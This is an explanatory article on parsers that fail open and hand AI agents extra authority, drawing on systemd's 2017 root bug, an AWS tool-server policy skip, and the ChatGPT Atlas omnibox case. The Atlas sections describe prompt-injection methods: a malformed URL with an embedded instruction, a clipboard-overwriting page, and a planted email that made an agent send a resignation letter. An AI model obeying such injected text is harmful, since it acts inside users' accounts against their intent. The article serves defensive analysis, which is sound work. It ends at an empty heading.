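# Fail-open fallbacks that give AI agents more authority when input cannot be parsed

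## What does it mean for an input parser to fail open?

Some web browsers have a single text field that takes either a web address or a command to a built-in AI assistant. If someone pastes a web address with a slash missing, the browser has to handle text that is neither a valid address nor written as a command.

It could show an error, which costs the user a few seconds. It could also hand the text to the assistant as a command, and then a broken address has more power than a working one. A working address only opens a page, while a command can set the assistant to reading mail or filling in forms under the user's own logins. (ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, did this with some malformed addresses.)

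A *parser* is code that turns raw input into a structure the rest of the program can act on, or reports that it cannot. Parsing fails when the input fits none of the forms the parser recognises, or more than one. A program's *fallback* is what it does when its normal handling fails. Security engineers say a program *fails open* if, when a check or parser fails, it lets the action go ahead anyway, or go ahead with more *authority*, meaning the effects the program can cause. A program that refuses the action *fails closed*.

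Fallbacks are important in AI *agents*, programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. That software often has to interpret free-form text, such as users' messages, web pages and the model's own replies. Much of this text is malformed or ambiguous, and the program reading it may have access to somebody's email or bank account.

### From input to action

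Suppose an agent tidies the files on a person's computer, and its model proposes deleting a file called draft.txt. The surrounding software parses the model's line of text into an operation (delete) and a target (draft.txt). It classifies the operation as one that destroys data rather than only reading it. It then checks whether the agent may delete files in that folder and, if so, deletes the file.

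Any of these steps can fail, and the program will do something when one does.

| Step | How it can fail | A cautious default | A default that adds authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receive | The line arrives with no record of who sent it | Discard it | Treat it as coming from the computer's owner |
| Parse | A quotation mark never closes, so the file name has no clear end | Report an error | Pass the whole line to the operating system to run as a command |
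| Classify | The operation is on neither the list of reading operations nor the list of destructive ones | Treat it as destructive | Treat it as reading |
| Check permission | The file of rules will not load | Refuse everything until it does | Skip the check |
| Act | The agent's account has no right to delete the file | Report an error | Try again from an administrator's account |

The defaults in the last column probably look helpful to the person who writes them. Each one keeps the product working after a small error, and the error is usually harmless.

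A programmer can create a fallback without ever having thought about the failure. If the code has a branch for each expected operation and none for the rest, execution continues to the next line, which becomes the fallback.

An agent's software usually goes through these steps more than once in a task, when a message or web page arrives and again when the model's reply has to be turned into an operation. Within each pass, the later steps receive only the output of the earlier ones. The permission check in the example receives "delete, draft.txt" instead of the original line of text, so if the parser got that wrong, the check evaluates the wrong action.

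### Authority is not capability

Authority is easy to confuse with capability, which is how able the agent's model is. A brilliant model whose software lets it read one folder cannot delete a file anywhere. A mediocre model with an administrator's password can wipe the machine. (Confusingly, older security writing uses "capability" for an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use some object, which is a form of authority.)

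OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for giving a model too much authority. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the term concerns the tools, credentials and scopes a model can reach, not what the model says. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives OWASP's three causes as too much functionality, permission and autonomy. The damage comes when software acts on model output that is unexpected, manipulated or ambiguous. Because ambiguous output is included, the definition covers parse failures even when there is no attacker.

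Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models. Constantin reports that 6,639 recorded incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioner consensus for the rest. So the rise is mostly evidence of what practitioners worry about, and only partly of what has gone wrong.

A fail-open fallback gives text more authority without changing the model's capability. When parsing fails, the text can trigger actions that it could not have triggered if the parser had read it correctly. Using a better model does not fix this. It may refuse suspicious commands more often, but it will also carry out the ones it accepts more competently, and the fallback will still send it text that was never a command.

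### Where prompt injection comes in

*Prompt injection* happens when a model follows text from an untrusted source as if its user had written it. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's mail, and an assistant asked only to summarise the page might obey. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP defines the term more broadly, as any input, even from a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

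The weakness arises because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It lists several defences under study, such as training models to prioritise instructions over data that resembles them, all of which try to impose that distinction. The NCSC prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning something that acts on another's behalf and that an outsider can trick into misusing its position.

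A fail-open parser is a different fault. It is in ordinary code, which can reliably distinguish a command from an address if someone writes it to. But the two faults are worse together. Someone attempting prompt injection normally has to get a model to treat a stranger's words as its user's. If the software has already labeled those words as a user's command because it could not parse them as anything else, the attacker has achieved most of this before the model reads them.

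OWASP advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past the model's handling of instructions, and limiting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. This seems right, but it depends on the surrounding code enforcing those limits even on input its programmers did not foresee.

### Fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a rule for this situation in 1975, long before language models, as one of eight design principles in a tutorial paper on protecting information in computers. They credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, still taught the passage to computer security students.

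The principle of *fail-safe defaults* is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and grants it only under specified conditions. The opposite design grants access by default and tries to identify the conditions for refusing it.

A list of the files an agent may open and a list of the files it may not open can produce the same results if both lists are complete. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument is about incomplete lists, and they pointed out that some objects in a large system will always get too little thought.

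Suppose a programmer leaves one entry off a list that controls which files an agent can open. If the list names permitted files, the agent cannot open a file it needs, so the user complains and somebody adds it. If the list names forbidden files and the missing entry is the payroll, the agent can open the payroll. Nothing draws attention to this mistake, because people doing their ordinary work don't test whether they can open files they shouldn't. It may remain until an attacker finds it or an accident exposes it.

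The argument for listing permissions relies on mistakes being noticed, not on programmers making fewer of them. Someone has to notice the refusal, which is more likely with a person at a terminal than with an agent working overnight. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

They also wrote that the principle covers a protection mechanism's inner workings as well as its outward appearance. This matters for parsers because nobody can list every malformed input in advance, so an input that fits no known form is a very clear case of something that got too little thought. Under fail-safe defaults, authority should come only from matching a recognised form, so such an input should get none.

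### The modern definition

The current name for breaking this rule is "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". It comes from *CWE-636*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. The entry describes a product that is designed to respond to an error by falling back to a state "less secure than other options that are available".

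That wording compares the fallback with the other available options, so a program that falls back to the safest state it can reach does not have this weakness, even if that state is not very safe. The fault is also in the design, so the program does what its designers specified and testing it against the specification will not find a bug.

MITRE attributes fail-open designs to a desire to "fail functional", which means keeping the product running to reduce administration and support costs. The entry's example is a network switch, which normally sends each piece of traffic only to the machine it is meant for. When the switch's address table overflows, it may go back to sending all traffic to every machine. The network stays up, but anyone listening on it can now read other people's traffic, and the administrator still believes that the switch is keeping the traffic separate.

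In 2025 OWASP added a category for the wider family of errors, A10 "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", to its general Top Ten, which is separate from its list for language models. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses in the category, including CWE-636 and "Missing Default Case in Multiple Condition Expression", which is the unwritten fallback described earlier. Many of the others, such as dividing by zero or printing sensitive details in an error message, have no direct connection with authority.

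The category is new to recent editions of the OWASP Top Ten, and Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) called it brand-new. But MITRE's records also place CWE-636 in "Improper Error Handling", a category from OWASP's 2004 list, so OWASP had raised the concern before.

### A check that breaks, and a parser that picks the stronger reading

"Fail open" can describe two different events. Either a permission check breaks and the action goes through unchecked, or a parser fails to parse its input and defaults to a reading that grants more authority than the correct one would have.

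Amazon disclosed an example of a broken check in July 2026. Its tool server lets AI assistants operate accounts on Amazon Web Services, its cloud platform. Users can give the server a security policy that forbids certain operations or puts conditions on them. According to the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *Non-exit on Failed Initialization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, the server loaded the data it needed to enforce that policy when it started up. If loading failed, the server started anyway and, in its default configuration, silently skipped the policy check on every request until someone restarted it.

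Amazon's advice to restart any server that had started "during degraded connectivity" suggests that a bad network connection at startup was enough to cause the failure, without an attacker. The permissions on the user's cloud account still limited what an assistant could do. The official record showed no known exploitation on the day of publication, and version 1.3.47 fixed the flaw.

MITRE's *CWE-455* includes a short program that looks up the current user's record, extracts a user number from it, and performs administrator functions if the number is 0. If the lookup fails because the database is slow to respond, the program never sets the number. The programming language treats an unset number as equal to 0, so the program treats an ordinary user as the administrator. MITRE notes that this can happen purely by accident.

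MITRE's catalogue puts both the Amazon flaw and the user-number program under CWE-455, which covers programs that carry on after a security-relevant error at startup and is itself a subtype of CWE-636. Amazon's check never ran, whereas the check in MITRE's program worked as written, but only after the program had replaced an unknown user number with 0, the administrator's number. Systemd, the program that starts background services on most Linux computers, made a similar substitution in a well-known case from 2017.

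This makes the parser's error the harder one to catch. A reviewer who checks whether every request goes through the permission check will find that it does, and the logs will show an ordinary request and approval. Even a check that follows Saltzer and Schroeder exactly, refusing everything without a positive grant, gives no protection, because the parser has supplied the grant. In the browser with the missing slash, the assistant may be right to carry out commands that its user types, but the user never typed a command.

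## Did software have this problem before AI agents?

Programmers wrote fail-open parsers long before language models had credentials. The 2017 systemd case is unusually well documented because developers publicly debated what a program should do with a line it can't interpret.

On Linux, systemd ran some services as *root*, the account with full authority over the machine, when administrators had assigned them to an ordinary account whose name began with a digit, such as "0day". A developer using the name mapleray discovered the flaw, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Systemd Gives Root Privileges to Invalid Usernames*. On 6 July 2017, Kurt Seifried (2017) gave it the public identifier CVE-2017-1000082 in a security mailing list thread, *systemd fails to parse user that should run service*, and described versions up to 233 as affected.

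### How "0day" became root

For each service, systemd reads a *unit file*, a short text file with one setting per line. The ExecStart setting gives the program to run, and the User setting names the account to run it under, which determines what files the program can access. Some Linux distributions accept "0day" as an account name. *Giving perspective on systemd’s “usernames that start with digit get root privileges”-bug* (Geniar, 2017) describes creating such an account on one of them, CentOS 7.3, and logging in to it.

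A unit file with the line User=0day then went through these steps:

1. systemd recognised "User" as one of its settings.
2. It compared "0day" with its own rules for account names, which did not allow a digit at the start, and the name failed.
3. It wrote a warning to the log and discarded the line.
4. The file now named no account, so systemd used the default for system services, which is root.
5. It started the service as root.

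On the mailing list, Casper Dik suggested looking up the name first, then trying to read it as an account number if that failed. "0day" isn't a proper number, so the second step should fail too. Simon McVittie (2017), a Debian developer, replied that it did fail, and that the problem was what systemd did next.

McVittie demonstrated this with a unit file containing User=7up, whose only job was to run a command that prints the account it is running under. The name 7up let him check whether systemd was misreading names as numbers. Linux also identifies accounts by number, and root is number 0, so a parser that read only the first digit of "0day" would arrive at root by mistake. The same parser would turn "7up" into 7, which on McVittie's machine was the account used for printing. The log showed a warning that systemd was "ignoring: 7up", and then the command's output, which gave the account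 as number 0, root. So systemd had correctly found the name invalid under its own rules, and had then started the service with full authority.

McVittie described two ways to interpret that failure. A program can conclude that "this line is nonsense" and ignore it, or it can treat the line as a failed attempt to name a user and refuse to load the file. systemd ignored the line, even though it had already matched the word "User" and so had enough information to refuse. Root was probably the one account the file's author did not mean, because anyone who wanted root could have left the line out.

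If the name looked valid but no such account existed, systemd refused to start the service, yet it ran the service as root if a typing error made the name look invalid. Michael Chapman (2017), in *Github systemd issue 6237*, a thread on systemd's mailing list, explained that systemd checks the form of a name when it loads the file but looks up the account only when it runs the command, because the account may not exist yet at loading time.

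The strict naming rules were a security measure. Lennart Poettering (2017), systemd's lead developer, pointed out in that thread that POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, permits a user named "1000" whose account number is 1001. User=1000 could then mean either the account named 1000 or the account numbered 1000. Refusing names that start with a digit seems a sensible way to prevent this, but systemd refused the name and still ran the service.

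### Why the developers chose to ignore bad lines

Patrick Volkerding suggested changing the default account from root to "nobody", which has very few rights. McVittie objected that services sharing that account have no protection from each other. He also explained that root was the default because many system services need it throughout, or need it briefly at startup before giving it up themselves. The developers could have required every file to name a user, as the comparable program dbus-daemon does, but imposing that rule in 2017 would have broken a great many existing files.

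There was a separate reason for ignoring bad lines. New versions of systemd add new settings, and many machines run old versions for years. If an old version refused any file with a setting it didn't know, software authors would have to wait for the slowest distributions to update before using new settings. McVittie noted that many of these settings are optional security restrictions. Ignoring unknown settings lets authors add the restrictions early, so newer machines benefit and older ones work as before. He called the choice between refusing and warning a trade-off on which reasonable people could differ.

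Zbigniew Jędrzejewski-Szmek, another systemd developer, applied this reasoning to User=0day. He wrote that it was essentially the same as Usre=0day, where the setting's name is misspelled. Systemd could not use either line and skipped both.

Felipe Sateler (2017), replying in the developers' thread, thought this was the root of the disagreement. He accepted that old versions should ignore unknown setting names. An invalid value for a known setting seemed different to him, because systemd can identify what the line is for even though it can't apply it. systemd can't determine whether a line with an unknown name changes a description or removes a dangerous permission, but it can determine that User=0day is meant to set whose authority the service gets.

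Sateler also found a case that his distinction does not settle. The SystemCallFilter setting limits which requests a service can make to the operating system's core, and it accepts shorthand names for groups of requests. If a later version of systemd adds a new shorthand name, an older version reads it as an invalid value for a known setting, as with "0day". Refusing the file would break something that works on newer machines, but ignoring the line would let the service run with more privileges than the file's author expected.

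He proposed basing the decision on who defines the valid values. systemd doesn't control the format of account names, so it should treat a bad one as an error that would have stopped the service anyway. It does define the filter shorthands, so an unfamiliar one may come from a later version, and systemd should allow some tolerance. This test is useful for compatibility but doesn't address the missing filter.

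### How much harm could it do?

Writing a system unit file already requires root. Geniar pointed out that an attacker would therefore have needed to trick an administrator into installing a bad file, or use some other flaw to write one. He thought this was an obvious bug that needed fixing, but much less alarming than the headlines suggested. The bug did not let everyone whose account name started with a digit become root.

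Harm seems more likely to come from an honest mistake. An administrator creates an account whose name begins with a digit, sets a network service to run under it, and believes that a break-in would expose only that account. Anyone who later finds a flaw in the service can use it to take over the whole machine.

Systemd warned about the line, logging several messages every time the service started, so McVittie rejected the complaint that it had ignored the line silently. But a day earlier, Chapman had written on the developers' list that "people simply don't look at logs". Poettering observed that nobody had noticed the strict naming rules for about three years, and took this as a sign that few people used names that broke them. Chapman suggested that those who did had never checked whether the setting worked. Poettering answered that anyone who writes a unit file should test it before deploying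 it.

Three years without complaints is weak evidence that nobody was affected. A service that runs as root by mistake usually works, and people rarely complain about having too many permissions, which is the argument for fail-safe defaults.

### What the fix changed

The developers first classified the report as "not-a-bug", and Martin Steigerwald (2017) wrote in the security list's thread that this upset him more than the flaw. But on 6 July, the day the flaw got its identifier, Jędrzejewski-Szmek wrote a patch that made systemd refuse to load a unit file with an error in certain critical settings. These include the account and group, the commands to run, the working directory and several security labels. Jędrzejewski-Szmek reasoned that a service that starts with one of these wrong will probably write files in the wrong place or run with the wrong permissions, so it is better to make the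 administrator correct the file first. Burton (2017), in *systemd*, reproduced the patch and its explanation while adding it to another Linux project. Gilbert (2017), in *sys-apps/systemd*, included a companion patch that extended the refusal to three more settings, among them the one that confines a service to part of the file system.

The fix didn't cover settings that only restrict a service, including SystemCallFilter. According to the current manual, systemd still only warns about settings it doesn't recognise.

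| Line in the unit file | Before the fix | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User= with a valid-looking name but no such account | Service fails to start | Service fails to start |
| User=0day | Warning; service runs as root | systemd refuses to load the file |
| Usre=0day | Warning; service runs as root | Warning; service runs as root |
| SystemCallFilter= with an unknown shorthand | Warning; service runs without that restriction | Warning; service runs without that restriction |

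Jędrzejewski-Szmek spared the restrictions because they are supplementary and not every machine supports them, so a service has to run correctly without them anyway. This argument is reasonable for reliability but less convincing for security, because a service that has lost a restriction will still run normally and nobody will have cause to investigate. The patch did give authors some control. On settings that support it, they can put a hyphen in front of the value to request that systemd tolerate an error there.

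The refusal was hard to understand at first. In *User=0day considered harmful in systemd*, a comment on the news site LWN, zuki (2017) reported that after the patch, the log showed the invalid user but gave the overall failure as an "Exec format error". The following June, Poettering (2018), in *core*, added a "bad-setting" state so that the error could show the actual cause.

Later still, the developers relaxed the naming rules, and systemd's User setting now accepts "0day" with a warning. The old policy had assumed that a future version might understand a value that the current one couldn't interpret. This turned out to be true for "0day", but it didn't justify running the service as root in the meantime.

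### "Be liberal in what you accept"

The current naming rules cite an older maxim, usually called the *robustness principle* or Postel's law. Jon Postel, who edited many of the Internet's early standards, put a version of it in the Internet Protocol specification of January 1980. *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* quotes the better-known wording from the 1981 standard for TCP: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". Postel worried that people would interpret a specification differently, however carefully he wrote it. Programs written by different people could still communicate if each program sent only clear messages and accepted slightly odd ones.

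In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) reassessed the robustness principle for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the design of Internet standards. They kept the parts about surviving software defects and attacks. Their definition of robustness to attacks already requires that invalid input not let its sender do anything otherwise forbidden. They objected to tolerating input that the specification never provided for.

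They argued that such tolerance gets worse over time. If existing programs accept a faulty message, the faulty program's developer has no reason to fix it. Newer programs must then accept the same fault to be compatible, and the fault eventually becomes part of the standard in practice. A fatal error gets someone's attention while the fault is still easy to repair.

An older statement of the principle, which Thomson and Schinazi quote, advises discarding faulty input when in doubt. This is usually cautious for a network message, because the receiver carries on as if nothing had arrived. systemd also discarded the faulty input, but that line limited the service's authority, so discarding it gave the service more authority. Whether discarding is safe depends on what the program does without the input.

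Thomson and Schinazi also distinguish tolerance from *extensibility*, the ability to add features later. A well-designed format says in advance what a program should do with elements it doesn't know, so new elements aren't unexpected. Some formats let an author mark an element that a receiver must either understand or refuse. systemd's rule for unknown setting names fits this description fairly well, but its treatment of invalid account names is harder to defend as extensibility, since nobody was planning to extend the set of valid names.

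A system can reject invalid input without shutting everything down. The standard for BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, originally required a network to reset its session with a neighbour that sent an invalid update. Many operators instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard set precise rules based on that practice. This keeps the session open without accepting the route in the malformed update.

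Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update. They also acknowledge that flexible formats can help when ordinary users write the input, as with web pages. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

A more demanding criticism comes from *language-theoretic security*, a school of research that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language with a grammar. The program should check the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it. In *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012) observed that generations of programmers had absorbed Postel's maxim from the software it shaped. *The Postel Principle Patch* rewrites the maxim's second half as "Be definite about what you accept", and concedes that being liberal worked best for simpler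 protocols.

Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, trace input-handling bugs to checking code that can't validate what the rest of the program assumes, and to *parser differentials*, in which two components interpret the same input differently. The systemd case contains a parser differential because the tool that created the account accepted "0day" and systemd did not.

Checking the whole unit file first would have prevented the service from running as root, because one invalid line would have made the file invalid. A strict check would also have rejected every file with a setting from a later version, unless the grammar reserved a place for future settings. The developers could reserve one because they control the format of unit files. Requests in ordinary English are much harder to check, because there is no grammar for everything a person might ask an assistant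 to do, as there is for web addresses. A program that treats any input other than a web address as a request hasn't checked whether the input is a request.

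## How did a malformed web address become a command in ChatGPT Atlas?

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser built around its ChatGPT assistant, on 21 October 2025. Three days later NeuralTrust, a company that sells security products for AI agents, reported that Atlas could mistake a malformed web address for an instruction from its user.

The flaw was in the browser's *omnibox*, the combined field for web addresses (URLs), searches and commands. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) includes a screenshot of the field, labeled "Ask ChatGPT or type URL". The same announcement introduced *agent mode*, in which ChatGPT clicks and types in web pages on the user's behalf. It was available as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. They could start it with a button, or ChatGPT could respond to a question by offering to open tabs and start clicking.

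### From address to instruction

NeuralTrust's account comes from a blog post by one of its engineers, Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*. It involves these steps:

1. A stranger writes a piece of text that begins like a web address and also contains an instruction in ordinary words. A small formatting error stops it from being a valid address.
2. The user puts the text into the omnibox, expecting a page to open.
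3. Atlas checks whether the text is a valid address and finds that it isn't.
4. Atlas treats the whole text as a prompt, meaning a message from the user to ChatGPT.
5. The agent carries out the instruction.

Step 3 was correct, just as systemd was correct under its own rules to reject "0day" as an account name. The fault is in step 4, because nothing had shown that the text was a request.

This part of the finding doesn't depend much on trusting NeuralTrust, because a field with that label has to send non-address text somewhere, and ChatGPT is the obvious place. SC Media's *ChatGPT Atlas address bar a new avenue for prompt injection, researchers say* reported that Atlas sent plain text to ChatGPT by default, while other browsers commonly run a web search on it.

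### What other browsers do with a failed address

For comparison, Mozilla's *Nontechnical Overview* gives the order in which Firefox tries to interpret what someone types into the address bar. Firefox first looks for keywords that the user or an add-on has set up, then for a familiar address that it can complete. Next it checks whether the text is a valid address, correcting a few common typing errors such as "mozilla.ogr". If none of these match, it searches for the text with the user's default search engine. If a hidden setting has turned off that search, Firefox tries to visit the text as an address, which normally leads to an error page when the address is malformed.

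Firefox also shows its best guess as the first item in a list below the field and updates it with each keystroke, so the user can see what pressing Enter will do.

A search is also a fallback, and it can expose a pasted private link by sending it to a search company. But a search has much less authority than an agent.

| What the browser does with the text | What that can cause |
| --- | --- |
| Opens it as an address | One page loads, and the user decides what to do there |
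| Shows an error | Nothing more happens until the user tries again |
| Runs a web search | A search company receives the text, and the user sees a list of results |
| Sends it to ChatGPT as a question | OpenAI receives the text, and the user sees an answer |
| Sends it to an agent without the user's logins | The agent can open sites, click and type as an anonymous visitor |
| Sends it to an agent with the user's logins | The agent can also act inside the user's accounts, for example in email or cloud storage |

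OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes listed things the agent could not do, including running code in the browser, downloading files, opening other apps on the computer and using saved passwords. These limits protect the user's computer more than the user's accounts. If the user is already logged in to a cloud storage site, an agent using the same browser doesn't need a saved password to delete files there.

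### Why the same-origin policy doesn't confine the agent

Under a browser rule called the *same-origin policy*, code on a page from one origin generally can't read pages from another. An *origin* is roughly a website, identified by the protocol, host name and port number in its address. If someone has their bank open in one tab and a stranger's blog in another, the blog's code can't read their balance, even though the browser is logged in to the bank.

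The same-origin policy restricts the code in web pages, not the person using the browser, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a blog's comment form in another. Jordà pointed out that it doesn't restrict an agent acting for that person either. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views pages and uses clicks and keystrokes "just as you would". If the agent copies the balance into the comment form, the bank and the blog each receive ordinary requests from a visitor, and no page's code has read anything from another origin.

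The omnibox makes this worse. A browser has to know which site code came from to apply the policy, but text in the omnibox doesn't belong to any site, even if the user just copied it from one.

Two days after the launch, MIT computer scientist Srini Devadas told Fortune that an assistant is only useful if it has the user's data and privileges, so if attackers can trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked". Nolan (2025) reported these comments, which apply to AI browsers in general, in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* before NeuralTrust had published anything.

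### The person who pastes the text

In most prompt injection against browsers, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page for an agent to read. The omnibox attack instead needs the user to put the text into the omnibox. Jordà wrote that the user "pastes or clicks" it there, and Tangermann, in *Serious New Hack Discovered Against OpenAI’s New AI Browser*, treated copying and pasting as a requirement.

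In Jordà's example, a "Copy link" button on a web page copies the attacker's text, and the user pastes it and presses Return. SC Media noted that the user might not notice anything odd at the end of the text until after submitting it. This seems likely, since real web addresses are often long and full of meaningless characters that people are used to ignoring.

The attack's reach is limited because it has to fool each user individually, whereas an instruction on a popular page can reach every agent that reads the page. But once a user has been fooled, the attacker's words arrive through a field that normally contains only what the user put there. Atlas had good evidence that the user had submitted the text, and treated this as evidence that the user intended the instructions in it.

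Pasting a link suggests that someone wants to open a page, but it is very weak evidence that they want to give an assistant an order, especially one they haven't read. Atlas could have recorded the text's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and who wrote it. Recording only that the user had pasted it would not have shown whether they meant it as an instruction, because people also paste genuine prompts.

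Text could also get onto the clipboard without the user copying it. Nolan reported a demonstration in which a web page had buttons that secretly copied text. When the Atlas agent worked through the page, it could overwrite the user's clipboard with a malicious link, which the user might later paste without realising. The demonstration used links to phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, rather than disguised instructions.

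On 28 October OpenAI gave agent tasks a clipboard separate from the user's. The release notes don't connect this change with any report. The separate clipboard would stop the agent from replacing what the user had copied, but it would not protect users who pressed a misleading "Copy link" button themselves.

### How much did NeuralTrust show?

NeuralTrust demonstrated that Atlas would open a website named in the disguised instruction. The site was NeuralTrust's own.

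The demonstration matters mainly because the agent followed words that its user had not meant as an instruction. The agent could do much more than open pages, so the worry is that it would follow other instructions too. Opening the wrong page is not very alarming on its own, because an attacker who can persuade someone to paste a link can already send them to a bad website with a working address. The disguised text does have the advantage that it can begin with the name of a site the person trusts and then open a different one.

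Jordà described a worse possibility, in which the text tells the agent to go to Google Drive and delete the user's Excel files. He wrote that the agent "may" do this using the user's logged-in session. The agent had the authority to delete cloud files, and OpenAI later listed this among the hypothetical effects of a successful attack. But nobody, including Jordà, showed that the model would follow such an instruction from the omnibox, or that it would do so without asking first. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to ask before "many important actions". The examples it later gave were completing a purchase and sending an email, so it is unclear whether deleting a file counted.

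It's also unclear how much a person had to do beyond pasting. Jordà doesn't say in the text whether agent mode was already on or whether ChatGPT asked before opening the site.

The claim that the disguised text gets fewer safety checks is an inference. Jordà stated it as fact when describing the attack, but later in the post he wrote only that omnibox prompts "may receive fewer checks" than content from web pages. He reported no test comparing the two. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Is Vulnerable to Jailbreaks* repeated the claim as fact and changed the comparison, writing that text accepted as an address faces fewer restrictions than text recognised as a prompt.

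Some version of his inference is probably true if "checks" includes the model's own training. OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, which it described as hidden in websites, emails and other sources, but the disguised text arrives as the user's own prompt. That doesn't mean Atlas switched off any other safeguards.

NeuralTrust had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound serious, and it published its findings the day it found the flaw. Its disclosure timeline has two entries, both for 24 October, and neither mentions contacting OpenAI. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish, but OpenAI didn't get that time, and readers didn't get a response from OpenAI that might have confirmed or disputed the details.

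News coverage made the evidence look stronger than it was. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* (2025), an entry in an online monitor of AI incidents, classed the flaw as an "AI incident" rather than a hazard. The software-generated explanation was that harm had been "realized as the vulnerability exists". The same software classed some of the individual news articles as describing a hazard, and noted for one of them that nobody had reported actual harm. The entry identifies no victim. (It also carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view.)

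### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not respond when The Register, a technology news site, asked for comment on NeuralTrust's finding, according to Tangermann. News reports instead quoted a long statement about prompt injection from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey had posted it by 22 October, two days before NeuralTrust published, so it can't have been a response to the finding.

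Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, reproduced much of the statement with comments. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He said that OpenAI had tested Atlas extensively, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and added systems to detect and block attacks. He also described two controls for users:

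- **Logged-out mode** lets the agent work without access to the user's credentials. Stuckey recommended it whenever a task didn't need the user's accounts, and suggested keeping logged-in use for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.
- **Watch mode** applies on sensitive sites. The agent pauses if the user moves away from the tab in which it is working.

Logged-out mode would have helped with the omnibox flaw because it reduces the agent's authority regardless of who wrote the instruction. A misrouted address could still have sent the agent to a bad website, but the agent couldn't have opened the user's Google Drive unless the user approved a login. But a person who pastes what they think is a link has no reason to consider which mode the agent is in.

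Watch mode is harder to assess. Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and Atlas carried on in both after he switched to another application. He also objected more generally to leaving security decisions to users. Two months later, Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, wrote that watch mode makes users confirm sensitive actions such as payments. Stuckey had described only a requirement to keep watching, and OpenAI's December post mentioned confirmation requests as something separate from watch mode.

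In that post, from 22 December, OpenAI compared prompt injection with scams aimed at people and made its most quoted statement on the subject, that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI had built an automated attacker, a language model trained by trial and error to write malicious instructions, test them on a simulated copy of the agent, and improve them. In one example, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox telling the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead.

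OpenAI responded to such attacks by training a new version of the agent's model to resist them and strengthening the safeguards around it. All Atlas users had the new model by the time of the post. This work is useful, but it concerns instructions that an agent finds while reading, and OpenAI didn't mention the omnibox. A programmer can change where a browser sends a failed address without solving prompt injection, so the prediction that prompt injection will never be fully solved doesn't justify the omnibox fallback. Jordà recommended making this change.

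Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that the underlying problem was delegating authority to a system without "strong isolation or a clear permission model". He doubted that finding individual attacks would change this without clearer limits on what AI browsers could do and whose instructions they should follow.

### Was the fallback ever changed?

There is no public record of a fix. OpenAI's release notes from Atlas's launch to 10 March 2026 don't mention any change to how the browser handled addresses it couldn't parse. Several updates in that period list only "bug fixes", so OpenAI may have changed this behavior without saying so.

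OpenAI did announce two changes that might each have turned some failed addresses into ordinary searches, but it described them as search features. In November 2025 it let users choose Google as their default search engine, and in January 2026 it added an "Auto" setting that switched between ChatGPT and Google depending on the query. Its help page on the address bar, *Browsing the Web with ChatGPT Atlas*, explains how to search and how to change the search engine but doesn't cover addresses that fail.

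In its update of 4 February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had improved automatic switching between agent mode and chat, and that fewer users should now "get stuck accidentally sending chat messages into agent mode". So text was reaching the agent by mistake in everyday use, with no attacker involved. This routing decision is different from the one NeuralTrust examined, but here too the error gave the text more authority.

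OpenAI has since closed Atlas, and the browser no longer receives updates (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported in July that OpenAI would close it on 9 August 2026 and move its agent features into a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI described the move as Atlas evolving into ChatGPT for browser-based agent work. None of these announcements links the closure to security or describes how the replacement handles a malformed address.

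### How other AI browsers route the same text

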